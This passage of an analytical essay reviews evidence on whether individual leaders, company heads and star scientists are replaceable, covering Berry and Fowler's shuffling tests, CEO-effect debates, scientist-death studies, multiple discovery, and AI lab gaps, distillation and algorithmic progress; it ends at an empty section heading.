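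Suppose a country grows by 4, 4 and 1% in three successive years, with leader A in charge for the first two and leader B for the third. Average growth is 3%, so the squared deviations from the average are 1, 1 and 4, which add up to 6. A's average is 4% and B's is 1%, so growth in every year equals the average for that year's leader. Differences between the leaders' averages therefore account for all 6 units of variation, and r-squared is 1.

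The only other order is B, A, A. B then gets the first year's 4, and A gets 4 and 1, which average 2.5. Each of A's years is 1.5 away from that average, so the leftover variation is 1.5² + 1.5² = 4.5, and r-squared is 1 − 4.5/6 = 0.25.

The true order fits far better, but this proves almost nothing, because with only two possible orders the true one would fit better half the time by luck. Ten such countries have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations of orders, so the true combination would fit best by luck only about once in a thousand times. The method therefore needs many leaders, with tenures of different lengths. If A and B had each served two years, swapping them would leave r-squared unchanged.

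The shuffling must keep each tenure in one block because good years tend to follow good years, so a mayor who serves during a long boom will seem to explain it. In the data on American mayors, the leader's identity accounted for 61% of the variation in employment growth, but the average was also 61% when the tenures were shuffled. The 61% is therefore not evidence that mayors affected employment growth.

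Some of Berry and Fowler's results appear below. The p-value is the proportion of shuffled orders that fit better than the true order, so a small value is evidence that leaders matter. Berry and Fowler estimated the share of variation due to leaders by comparing the results with simulations in which that share went no higher than 30%. Where the entry is 30%, the actual share may be higher.

| Leaders | Outcome | Share due to leaders | p-value |
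|---|---|---|---|
| National leaders, all countries | Economic growth | 24% | 0.003 |
| National leaders, always autocracies | Economic growth | 23% | 0.053 |
| National leaders, countries that changed regime | Economic growth | 26% | 0.006 |
| National leaders, always democracies | Economic growth | 0% | 0.506 |
| US governors | State revenue | 30% | below 0.001 |
| US governors | Property crime | 18% | 0.038 |
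| US governors | Employment | 0% | 0.998 |
| US mayors | Employment | 7% | 0.429 |
| Company heads | Cash holdings | 22% | 0.030 |
| Company heads | Return on assets | 0% | 0.411 |
| Professional football coaches | Wins | 21% | 0.015 |
| Professional basketball coaches | Wins | 30% | below 0.001 |

Berry and Fowler conclude that a one-standard-deviation increase in the quality of a national leader raises growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year, nearly the same as Jones and Olken's estimate. Berry and Fowler seem to have multiplied the 24% by the 6-point standard deviation of growth. If the 24% is a share of variance, as r-squared is, they should have taken its square root first, which would give 2.9 points. The finding that national leaders matter does not depend on this step, but the close agreement with Jones and Olken on the size of the effect might.

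Governors apparently affected their states' revenue but not employment. The results hardly changed when Berry and Fowler removed the average difference between Democrats and Republicans, so party alone does not explain them. Mayors had no detectable effect on any of the six outcomes, including crime. Coaches had an effect in every sport studied. The estimates were larger for college football than for professional football, and Berry and Fowler suggest that this is because college coaches also recruit the players.

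The test usually misses leader effects that account for only about 5% of the variation, though it detects most of those above 15%. Berry and Fowler also assumed that leaders affect outcomes only while they are in office, so if a leader starts a ten-year project and leaves after three years, the test does not count the project's final outcome as part of that leader's effect.

### Whether autocrats really matter more

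Easterly and Pennings asked which leaders had been good or bad for growth. They compared growth under each leader with growth in the region and under the same country's other leaders, then shrank the result to allow for noise, much as in the calculation at the start of this section. Of the 646 leaders who had served at least three years and had complete data, only 44 had an effect statistically distinguishable from zero. Deng Xiaoping, whom many credit with China's boom, was not among them, because Chinese growth was volatile and was also high under other leaders. Dwight Eisenhower and Richard Nixon were both on the list of leaders who were bad for growth.

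Democratic leaders made up 36% of those 44, though only 27% of the whole group. Autocrats may still affect the economy more, with effects that are harder to detect, which would reconcile this result with Jones and Olken. Easterly and Pennings estimated that leader quality had a standard deviation of 1.35 points in autocracies and 1.04 in established democracies, but other fluctuations in growth were almost twice as large in autocracies, at 5.0 points against 2.6. Ignoring country differences, leader quality would account for about 27% of the variation in average growth over a five-year tenure in an autocracy and 44% in a democracy.

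The difference between 1.35 and 1.04 was not statistically significant. Easterly and Pennings softened their conclusion slightly in the journal version, *Leader value added* (2025), where they wrote that leaders in non-democracies were "not much more likely" to stand out. All three studies found that national leaders affect growth, but the evidence that constraints reduce this effect is weaker. Two did not find an effect in democracies, and the third estimated a smaller effect there but could not rule out that it was as large as in non-democracies.

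Good selection might explain part of the gap. Berry and Fowler point out that democracies may choose competent leaders more consistently, so each leader could be important yet differ little from the next. Jones and Olken tried to separate selection from constraint by comparing autocrats who had seized power with those who had gained it in other ways. The effects looked somewhat stronger among those who had seized power, but there were only 13 deaths in each group.

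Research on average growth also suggests that constraints on leaders matter. *The Personalist Penalty*, a study of up to 179 countries from 1960 to 2010, found that autocracies grew more slowly than democracies only when they were personalist, meaning that the ruler had unchecked authority. A summary by the Becker Friedman Institute contrasts Saddam Hussein's Iraq, a personalist regime, with Singapore, where a ruling party constrained its leaders. The finding concerns average growth, not how much growth varied from one ruler to the next, so it supports Jones and Olken only indirectly.

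All these methods attribute colleagues' achievements to the person at the top. Easterly and Pennings's list of good leaders includes Emílio Médici, who ruled Brazil during its boom in the early 1970s, although they note that his finance minister, Delfim Netto, often gets the credit. A study of AI companies would have the same difficulty separating a chief executive's effect from that of a chief scientist who arrived at about the same time.

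### Company heads

Companies are a closer comparison for AI than countries, but the research on them is more divided. Most studies look at how profit varies between companies and years, remove the variation due to the year, the industry and the company, and see how much of the rest is associated with particular CEOs. The most common estimates are near 15%, according to *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance* (Quigley and Graffin, 2017).

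Markus Fitza argued in 2014 that most of the apparent effect of company heads on profit could be luck. He kept the real companies and tenures but replaced the profits with random numbers. The heads still appeared to explain 13.3% of the variation, compared with 17.7% in the real data. He calculated that only 3.9 to 5.0% could clearly be distinguished from chance.

The random numbers produce an effect because the analysis gives each company head a separate average, and extra averages always fit some of the noise. Quigley and Graffin repeated the exercise with data on 1,399 companies and 3,627 heads, so distinguishing the heads added 2,228 averages to a dataset of 20,348 yearly observations. Noise alone should give an apparent effect of about 2,228/20,348, or 10.9%, and they found 11.0%.

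Quigley and Graffin replied that standard corrections deal with this problem. Adjusted r-squared, which penalises a model for each added variable, gave heads an effect of 13.0% in the real data and zero in the random data. A multilevel model, which groups heads within companies and companies within industries, gave 21.8% and 0.1% respectively. But Fitza (2017), in *How much do CEOs really matter?*, found that under more realistic assumptions about luck, the effect was almost indistinguishable from chance regardless of the method.

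Berry and Fowler's results help show why the corrections may not be enough. Fitza's original random numbers were independent from year to year, whereas real luck often comes in runs, such as a boom that lasts for most of one person's tenure. Adjusted r-squared corrects for the number of variables but not for runs of good years. In the data on mayors, it was still 0.525 after Berry and Fowler had shuffled the terms of office.

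The same objection applies to *Managing with Style* (2003), in which Marianne Bertrand and Antoinette Schoar relied partly on adjusted r-squared to conclude that individual managers affect company policies. Berry and Fowler retested the nine outcomes of greatest interest in that study, including investment, debt and advertising, on nearly 600 large American companies and found a significant result only for cash holdings. Nine independent tests at the 5% level have a 37% chance (1 − 0.95⁹) of producing at least one false positive, so this single result is weak evidence of a distinctive personal style.

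Company heads may still have an effect. In *The CEO effect and performance variation over time*, Rönkkö, Maheshwaree and Schmidt (2023) concluded that it is also unwarranted to claim that the effect is almost indistinguishable from chance. Some researchers have instead tested whether knowing who runs a company helps to predict its results in data not used to fit the model. *Revisiting the CEO effect through a machine learning lens*, which used 1,245 companies and 1,779 heads over 20 years, found that earlier findings held up poorly under this test. *Contextualized CEO Effect* did better by using text about heads' backgrounds and their companies' circumstances, which raised the r-squared of performance predictions by 3.54 percentage points. The improvement was larger in uncertain times, as Greenstein's conditions would suggest, but it was still modest.

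Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (2020), in *Do CEOs Matter?*, matched hospital records to 12,753 Danish companies to measure how a CEO's illness affected profitability. A ten-day hospital stay reduced operating profitability by half a percentage point, or 5.8% of its average. The illness of another senior manager had about half as much effect. Because running a failing company might make a CEO ill, they repeated the analysis using only illnesses that medical research does not link to stress, and the result held.

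This is strong evidence that companies need their heads, but it does not answer the question in the replacement test. Like Dahl's measure of power, a study of hospital stays compares an active head with one who does little, not with a permanent successor. A company could suffer badly for two weeks without its head and then do as well as before under a new one. Bennedsen and colleagues can therefore be right that heads matter even if Berry and Fowler are right that it usually makes little difference who the head is.

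The Danish study also found large effects in family firms and in firms with no board of directors. This resembles the contrast between autocrats with and without political parties, and is the closest these studies come to evidence about founders who control their companies.

### From growth and profit to the direction of AI

None of these studies measured which technologies a company builds or whom it allows to use them. Growth and profit depend on many people's decisions, while one executive may be able to decide whether to publish a model's weights. This is a reason to expect that leaders affect the direction of AI development more than they affect a company's profits.

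Several results fit this expectation. Governors affected their states' revenue more clearly than they affected employment. Jones and Olken found that inflation, which depends heavily on government policy, changed when autocrats died. College basketball coaches differed more in how fast their teams played than in how far ahead they finished. Wealth and Society's *HEC Paris study links CEO influence to a 30% difference* reports that company heads have a large effect on their companies' social responsibility, though chance can inflate such figures, as it did in the studies of profit.

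But different people may make the same choice even when each has control over it. Football coaches can order their teams to pass or run more, yet Berry and Fowler found little sign that coaches differed in how much their teams did of each. They suggested that most coaches follow the same rules of thumb. Jones and Olken found no clear change in trade policy or armed conflict after leaders died, although wars were too rare for a firm conclusion about them. Heads of AI companies who compete for the same customers and watch the same rivals might also make similar decisions about releases, even if nobody could overrule them.

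Some founders in the AI industry hold enough votes that other shareholders cannot dismiss them. They may resemble Jones and Olken's unconstrained rulers more than the ordinary company heads in Berry and Fowler's data, most of whom presumably answered to a board that could replace them. If so, the weak results for company heads in general provide little evidence about these founders.

The studies support part of the comparison, since rulers had larger effects on growth when they had no parties or legislatures, and heads of Danish companies had larger effects on profit when they had no boards. None of the studies tested whether voting control has the same consequences as ruling without a legislature, or whether the effect extends to safeguards and releases. There is also reason to doubt the comparison because researchers who dislike a founder's decisions can move to a competitor far more easily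 than most people can leave a dictatorship, and customers can switch too. Many of the Danish companies were probably small, with heads who did much of the daily work themselves, so the effect of losing one for ten days may reflect workload more than authority.

The same methods would be hard to apply directly to AI companies because there are so few. Suppose five frontier developers had each had two successive leaders, with tenures of different lengths. The shuffling test could order the leaders within companies in only 2⁵ = 32 ways, so the lowest possible p-value would be 1/32, or about 0.03. With four companies it would be 1/16, or about 0.06, so no result could reach the usual 5% threshold.

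Such a test can't use a company that has only ever had one head, because the head's effect can't be separated from the company's. Quigley and Graffin removed all these companies from their data, and they would have had to leave out Anthropic, which Dario Amodei has led since it was founded. The same problem makes it hard to measure the people Hook called event-making. Easterly and Pennings acknowledge that their method gives too little credit to leaders such as Nelson Mandela and Deng, who may have changed their countries permanently, because good years under their successors count against them. A founder who set a company's habits would look unimportant for the same reason if later heads kept to them.

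## Studies of scientists: deaths, dismissals and simultaneous discovery

Scientists are easier to study than presidents or company heads because there are many more of them and their publications show what each one worked on and when. Economists have used these publications to find out what changes when a leading scientist dies, much as Jones and Olken used the deaths of national leaders.

### What collaborators lose

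In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) studied 112 eminent American life scientists who died suddenly while still doing research, at an average age of 57. The 112 came from a pool of 10,349 elite scientists (about 5% of the profession) with large grants, many citations, many patents or major honours. They had 5,267 co-authors on the faculties of American medical schools. The economists matched almost every co-author with a scientist who had a similar career and publication record but had worked with a star who survived. They then counted each person's papers year by year, giving more weight to papers in often-cited journals.

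After a star scientist died, the co-authors' output fell by 8.2% relative to their counterparts. Part of this fall was inevitable because joint papers with the star ended, but the co-authors' output of papers with other people also fell, by 5.3%. The decline took three or four years to become statistically clear and showed no sign of reversing.

Azoulay and colleagues then looked for the reason for the decline. The average pair had last published together nine years before the death, so the loss of a working partner explains little. Output fell no more among co-authors at the star's own institution than among those elsewhere. Whether the star had recently sat on a committee that awards government grants did not seem to matter either, but this is a weak test because only five of the 112 had. Similarity of topic mattered much more. The estimates imply that output fell by about 17% among the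 quarter of co-authors whose topics overlapped most with the star's, and by about 6% among the rest. Losing the star's ideas apparently hurt co-authors' output more than losing the star's connections.

This finding covers only people who had worked with the stars, so it doesn't show that stars are irreplaceable. That depends on what the whole field would have produced without them, and other scientists may have taken over the work that the co-authors no longer did.

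### What outsiders gain

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), by Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, also covered scientists who had not worked with the stars. It used a larger group of 452 stars who had died between 1975 and 2003, not all of them suddenly. For each paper that a star had published as head of a laboratory in the last five years of life, software used words and keywords to find other papers on the same subject, ignoring who had written or cited them. Each set of related papers counted as a subfield. The economists compared the 3,076 subfields that had lost a star with 31,142 similar ones whose stars were still alive.

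Former co-authors published 20.7% less in the subfield after the star's death. (The earlier study found a smaller fall, but it counted everything the co-authors published, on any subject.) Everyone else published 8.6% more. Co-authors had written only about 11% of the papers in these subfields, so the smaller percentage rise outweighs the larger fall:

0.11 × (−20.7%) + 0.89 × 8.6% = +5.4%

The economists' direct estimate was that the total rose by 5.2%, which was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Losing a star changed who worked in the subfield but did not shrink it. Most of the additional papers came from scientists who had published little or nothing in the subfield before. They worked on its central questions, but they drew on newer research in other areas and mostly did not build on the star's work. The increase was largest among papers that later became very highly cited.

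Few of the stars had formal power to block outsiders. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 served on a government grant committee and only three edited a journal. Entry rose mainly in subfields that had lost one of the most eminent stars, so Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a dominant figure. The star's former co-authors may sometimes have continued to discourage them. Entry seemed weaker where co-authors sat on grant committees or formed a close circle, though many of these differences were not statistically significant.

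A star can apparently influence the direction of research, meaning the questions and methods that scientists pursue, without giving orders. Dahl's measure of power would miss this influence, because a star may deter outsiders without doing anything. The effect on the pace of research is less clear. The newcomers did not publish more in total, so their extra papers in the star's subfield replaced papers they would have written on other subjects.

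A celebrated AI researcher who favours one way of building models might discourage alternatives in the same way. To detect this, an analyst would have to compare the methods behind the papers or models that appeared after such a person left, not just count them.

### People and buildings

People who study AI disagree about whether talent or computing power matters more to a company's success. The closest thing to a controlled comparison between people and equipment comes from Germany in the 1930s and 1940s. After taking power in 1933, the Nazi government dismissed university scientists who were Jewish or politically unwelcome. Göttingen lost many of its leading mathematicians, while some departments elsewhere lost nobody. Allied bombs later destroyed some departments' buildings and spared others. Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, used both events for this comparison because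 neither depended on a department's future productivity.

Losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the reduction persisted in the long run. Losing 10% of its buildings and equipment to bombing temporarily reduced output by 0.05 standard deviations. If output followed a bell curve, the loss of scientists would move a typical department from the 50th percentile to the 42nd, while the loss of buildings and equipment would move it to the 48th.

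The damage seems to have come from the absence of the dismissed scientists, not from any effect on those who stayed. *Peer Effects in Science* (2012), Waldinger's earlier study of the same dismissals, found that scientists did not become less productive when their department lost good colleagues. This agrees with the finding that co-authors at the same institution as a star scientist who had died suffered no extra loss.

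The German case is good evidence that money can rebuild a laboratory more easily than a group of excellent scientists. It is weaker evidence about AI, because a mathematician in the 1930s needed little more than a library, while training a leading model takes a great many chips. A tenth of a department's staff and a tenth of its buildings may also have cost very different amounts, so a company can't use the four-to-one ratio to decide how to divide its budget.

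Many of the dismissed scientists continued their work in Britain or the United States, so a department's loss was not the same as the world's. Researchers who leave one AI company likewise often go to another. The comparison also concerns a tenth of a department's staff, which leaves open whether any one scientist was irreplaceable.

### Simultaneous discovery

A death late in a scientist's career can't show whether someone else would have made that scientist's famous discoveries. Sometimes we know the answer, because someone else also made them.

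In 1922 the American sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently at about the same time. According to AcaWiki's summary of their article, *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that an invention does not depend on a single inventor and is inevitable once its preconditions exist. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, agreed that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough researchers are paying attention to the problem. He added that people, including Macaulay, Engels and Einstein, had repeatedly rediscovered this idea too.

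Two years earlier he had gone further, with a hypothesis quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science* that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", so that the ones needing a special explanation are those that happened only once. He used the example of Henry Cavendish, who left many discoveries unpublished that other scientists made again without knowing of his work. On this view, in many other cases a second scientist was working towards the same discovery but stopped after reading that somebody else had already made it. That must happen quite often, but it makes the hypothesis very hard to refute, since any discovery with a single discoverer can count as a multiple that publication interrupted.

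Mark Lemley, a law professor, extended the argument to patents in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2012). He argued that nearly every important invention was made at almost the same time by two or more teams working separately. Others had already developed the light bulb, for instance, when Edison found a better filament for it.

In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, Brian Potter recounts that Alexander Graham Bell's telephone application reached the patent office a few hours before Elisha Gray's in 1876. Bell's company then fought Western Union, which owned the rights to Gray's invention, until 1879. Without Bell, the telephone would probably have appeared at about the same time, but a different company might have owned it and decided who could use it. Bell could therefore have greatly influenced the direction of the telephone business while hardly affecting the pace of invention.

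In *The ‘lone genius’ myth is wrong and it’s holding back your business*, Muthukrishna (2026) attributes such coincidences to what he calls the collective brain. New ideas are mostly combinations of old ones, so once the old ideas have spread through a society, many people can make the same new combination at once. In research with the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, he argued that larger and better connected populations innovate faster for this reason. In the article, which also promotes a company he advises, he applies the idea to AI and writes that any number of people could have had the success of Altman or Amodei if they had got there first. Even if he is right, those people might not have made the same choices.

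### Problems with the lists

Lists of simultaneous discoveries are weaker evidence than they look, partly because the discoveries were often not the same. The historian Thomas Kuhn found surprisingly little in common among the papers of twelve people credited with discovering the conservation of energy in the first half of the nineteenth century.

It is also hard to establish that two discoveries were independent. Muthukrishna writes that Newton and Leibniz discovered calculus without communicating, but Newton sent Leibniz two letters about his mathematics in 1676, through the secretary of the Royal Society. Most historians still think Leibniz discovered calculus independently, but the letters were enough to sustain a long quarrel about whether he had.

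The biggest problem with lists of simultaneous discoveries is that they leave out discoveries that only one person made. As Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?*, they therefore prove that multiple discovery is possible but not that it is common.

Studies that also count discoveries made by only one team find low rates of simultaneous discovery. Structural biologists deposit their models of proteins in a shared database before publication, so the database shows when separate teams were working on the same protein. This happened for only 2.9% of proteins. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63% said that somebody had beaten them to a result at least once, but Clancy estimates from the same survey that the risk for any one project was about 2.5%. From 1998 to 2014, the US patent office received millions of applications that it later approved, but it decided only 1,329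 disputes between rival claimants to an invention.

These rates give a rough idea of how long the world would have waited for a missing discovery. If the probability that somebody else makes it is 2.5% each year, the probability that nobody makes it within 20 years is 0.975²⁰, or about 0.60. By this calculation, most research would go undone for decades without the people who did it.

The calculation probably overstates the importance of individuals. It treats all ideas alike, whereas Clancy concludes that independent discovery is relatively common for ideas that people know will be big. It also counts only rivals who reach the same result, but a company that wants a cheaper way to train models can use any method that works about as well as its competitor's.

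Kelly (2010), a writer on technology, defends the older view by citing the psychologist Dean Simonton, who reanalysed Ogburn and Thomas's list and concluded that inventors were interchangeable. Simonton found that the numbers of double, triple and larger coincidences followed a Poisson distribution, the pattern that chance produces when many people each have a small probability of success. But inventors can be interchangeable without their inventions being inevitable. If each possible discovery has one successful discoverer on average, the Poisson formula implies that 26% have two or more, 37% have exactly one, and 37% have none.

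Wars and political divisions offer another test, because they stop scientists from reading each other's results. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, whose work Clancy describes, found that the share of citations to the other side's papers fell by 85% after the First World War began. The two sides' paper titles also became less similar with each year of fighting.

Soviet and American mathematics diverged in a similar way during the Cold War. After it ended, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis took a problem he had been unable to solve for 20 years to a Soviet colleague. He had already asked everyone in America who might have known the answer, but Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems.

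Soviet and American mathematicians would not have come to work on such different subjects if scientists everywhere were bound to make the same discoveries at about the same time. Part of the difference may be due to Andrei Kolmogorov, who built up a school of mathematics in Moscow over four decades. The economists George Borjas and Kirk Doran argue that Americans did less work in the school's subfields because they had nobody like him and his student Vladimir Arnold.

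### How a few people can do much of the work and still be replaceable

Scientific output is very unequal. Alfred Lotka found in 1926 that the number of authors with n papers is roughly proportional to 1/n². If nobody writes more than 100 papers, this rule implies that 61% of authors write only one, while the 6% who write at least ten produce about 45% of all papers. Azoulay and colleagues cite this inequality as a reason for studying star scientists. But it doesn't show who else would have done the work if they had not, so it doesn't settle the argument in favour of the individual approach.

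One star researcher can be easy to replace even when the stars as a group are not. In a hypothetical field, 100 researchers are all looking for the same discoveries and together make one a year on average. Six stars make 45% of the discoveries, or 7.5% each. If one star leaves, the rate falls from 1 to 0.925 a year and the average wait for a discovery rises to 1/0.925 = 1.08 years, a delay of about a month. If all six leave, the rate falls to 0.55 and the wait rises to 1.82 years, a delay of about ten months.

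The result holds only if everyone is looking for the same things. If one of the six is working on a problem that nobody else has noticed, the wait for that discovery could be decades, even if the star's share of total output is still 7.5%. To judge whether a researcher is replaceable, an analyst should therefore find out how many others are close to the same result, which a count of the researcher's papers doesn't show.

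Merton similarly reconciled genius with multiple discovery by thinking of a genius as someone whose discoveries would otherwise have required many other scientists. He found that about 30 other people had between them made at least 32 of the physicist Lord Kelvin's discoveries. No single person could have replaced Kelvin, even though others could have made each of these discoveries without him.

### Differences between universities and AI companies

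Nearly all this evidence comes from academic science. Azoulay and colleagues, who studied the deaths of star scientists, expect that where research needs expensive, specialised equipment, the rules for using it will tend to favour insiders as successors. Frontier AI is such a field. If a company's leading researcher left, their colleagues might keep control of the chips, which would shut out outsiders with different ideas. Azoulay and colleagues also leave open whether their results apply to industrial research, where companies choose problems partly by what the market rewards.

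Secrecy could make individuals harder to replace in AI than in biology. A biologist's published papers remain available after the biologist dies, but AI companies keep some of their methods secret, and a researcher who leaves may know things that nobody has written down. But a researcher who moves to a competitor can take that knowledge along, which would make the competitor's staff better substitutes for the people who stayed at the original company.

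The deaths also came too late to measure some kinds of influence. The 452 stars died at a median age of 61, and many had already done the work that made their subfields worth entering. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang could think of no experiment that would measure what a field gained from a star during the star's lifetime. The founder of a field is the scientific equivalent of Hook's event-making person, and studies of deaths will underestimate such people for the same reason that studies of leaders do.

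The largest difference is authority. A professor can discourage people at other universities from entering a subfield but cannot forbid it. None of these studies measured a binding decision like a company head's choice to publish a model's weights.

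## Records of AI research: how far progress depends on particular people

AI papers and model releases have dates, so an analyst can try the replacement test by checking how long other teams took to reach the same result. The delay is hard to interpret because the other teams usually knew about the first result and could sometimes copy from it.

### Discoveries that several teams made

Several people discovered backpropagation, the method by which nearly all neural networks learn. It works backwards from a network's error to calculate how much each weight contributed, so that software can adjust all the weights at once. Seppo Linnainmaa, a Finnish student, published the underlying calculation in 1970 without applying it to neural networks. Paul Werbos described a similar method in his 1974 Harvard thesis and saw that it could be used for neural networks. David Parker and Yann LeCun each developed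 a version around 1985, and David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it famous in 1986 with an article in *Nature*.

Without those last three, the field would still have had the method. It is less certain that anyone would have used it, because Werbos's thesis had attracted little attention for a decade. The 1986 article won people over by showing that networks trained this way developed useful internal representations that nobody had designed. So the three men had almost no influence on when somebody found backpropagation, but perhaps a good deal on when other researchers took it up.

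Reasoning models are a more recent case. OpenAI released the first well-known one, o1, on 12 September 2024. It was trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering, using reinforcement learning, in which software rewards a model for good results. OpenAI showed that accuracy rose with more training and more time spent reasoning, but it kept the training method secret and hid the raw reasoning from users. On 20 January 2025, 130 days later, the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI released similar models, R1 and Kimi k1.5, with papers explaining how they had made them. On a 2024 American mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8%, Kimi k1.5 77.5% and OpenAI's December version of o1 79.2%.

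The two Chinese recipes were alike and fairly simple. Both teams mainly rewarded correct final answers, and neither used the elaborate search procedures that many outsiders had assumed were OpenAI's secret. This suggests that the method did not depend on rare individual talent. But both teams knew of OpenAI's work, and knowing that a problem can be solved is a good reason to continue after first attempts fail. DeepSeek was already heading in that direction, since it had published the reinforcement learning algorithm behind R1 in February 2024, seven months before o1. Without o1's example, it might still have needed much longer than four months.

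The case is also unusually useful for separating the pace of AI development from its direction. DeepSeek and Moonshot reached nearly the same result on the same day, but DeepSeek published R1's weights while Moonshot kept those of Kimi k1.5 private.

### How far behind the followers are

Analysts now regularly measure this kind of delay by comparing open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. They count the months between the release of an open-weight model and that of the earliest closed model with the same test score. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, for example, reports that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched OpenAI's GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months.

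Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language models, calculated in December 2026 that the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models. The research group Epoch AI found an average gap of four months since January 2026 on its index of general capability. The gap is wider in cybersecurity, at six to seven months according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The British government's AI Security Institute found a similar cybersecurity gap of four to seven months for two recent models, down from six to ten through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*).

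The size of the measured gap depends on the test. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on those with secret questions. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the larger figure is probably more accurate for that period. A single release can also change the estimate. In this comparison the gap was smallest around the time of R1, but *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts the peak, nearly ten months, at the release of DeepSeek's previous model only a month earlier.

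The gap between the leading company and its nearest rival, whether the rival's models are open or closed, is more relevant to the replacement test. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's index. If either company had shut down, customers could still have bought a model with the same score. The companies' unreleased models may differ more in ability than the ones they sell, but outsiders can't check this.

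If the gap between AI companies is short, and the companies behind could have kept making progress without a leader to follow, any one person would seem to have very little effect on the pace of AI. If losing a whole company would delay progress by only three months, losing one of its researchers should usually delay it by less.

### Copying from the leader

Leading developers may not be able to keep their advances to themselves, because others can use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (AsiaOne, 2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, which found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. In November 2024, two months after the release of OpenAI's o1, researchers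 at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 of its answers, translated them with another OpenAI model and built 10,750 bilingual examples, which they used to train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The researchers warned that relying on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

A US official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Each side has an interest in its answer. The documents show that distillation is common, but not how much of the catching up it explains.

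In a simple model, a leader improves by one unit a month. A follower gains 0.6 of a unit a month from its own research, plus 0.1 for every unit by which it trails, because it can learn more from a leader that is further ahead. The gap settles at four units, or four months of the leader's progress, since 0.6 + 0.1 × 4 = 1. If the leader and all its models then disappear, the follower must gain 16 units at 0.6 a month to reach the level the leader would have reached in a year. That takes about 27 months, so losing the leader delays progress to that level by about 15 months, even though the follower was only four months behind.

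If the follower instead gained 0.9 by its own research and only 0.025 per unit of gap, the gap would also settle at four months. But the follower would then need only 18 months to gain the 16 units, and losing the leader would delay progress by six months. An analyst who sees only the four-month gap can't tell the two cases apart.

Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, points out that prominent American developers have also built products on Chinese open-weight models. Distillation can't transfer all of a leading model's abilities, so the leading company is harder to replace than the short gap suggests. But this does not show that any particular person at that company is hard to replace.

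### Dividing progress between computing power and methods

Another way to judge how much depends on researchers is to ask how much progress came from their ideas and how much from larger computers. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected results for about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They fitted an equation in which a model's prediction error falls as the model and its training data grow, and also falls from year to year as methods improve. The yearly improvement then converts into an equivalent amount of computing power:

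effective compute = physical compute × 2^(months / 8)

The compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Between 2014 and 2023, better methods had the same effect as multiplying compute by about 22,000, while physical compute grew by a factor of about a million. Ho and colleagues also divided the gains in performance using Shapley values, a technique from game theory that adds factors one at a time in every possible order and averages what each one adds. Computing power accounted for 60 to 95% of the gains and methods for 5 to 40%.

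That statistical estimate could not show which ideas had mattered. To find out, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, replaced individual components of a small modern transformer with older versions and measured how much extra compute the model then needed to reach the same error. Most changes since 2017 had reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped, so all the changes together, including the move to the transformer, reduced it by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 found by multiplying the separate gains.

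The missing gains appeared when they compared the transformer with its predecessor, the LSTM, at different sizes. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at one level of performance and 29 times at a more demanding one. By extrapolating this trend to the computing budgets of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues got a factor of 352. They attributed a further factor of 3.7 to a better balance between model size and data, which researchers at DeepMind published in 2022, and 2.6 to everything else they included:

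352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400

Their own total is 3,360. The first two changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale, which suits factors that multiply. They had to extrapolate a long way, because their largest transformer had 29 million parameters and the biggest models of 2023 had hundreds of billions. When they varied the trend by 25%, the two changes still made up most of the total. But the total is 6.5 times smaller than the estimate by Ho and colleagues. Better data may explain part of the difference, and Epoch AI suggests that most of what people call algorithmic progress might come from data quality.

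*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) covers 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It estimates how much a model's training compute, release period and developer each contribute to its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. A tenfold increase in compute would raise a score of 50% to about 69%. Among the highest-scoring models, compute accounted for 80 to 90% of performance. Compute at the frontier had grown by a factor of nearly 5,000, while methods available to everyone had improved by a factor of 7.5.

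The developer accounted for about 14% of the differences between all 809 models. Chance, which inflated the estimates for company heads, would explain only about 1.5% here, because the analysis added just 12 extra averages for 809 models. Some estimates for the ten major developers alone were as high as 34%, but the smallest of those samples had only 61 models, and chance could produce about 15% there. Efficiency also varied within companies. After allowing for developer and date, a model at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th.

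### From inputs to people

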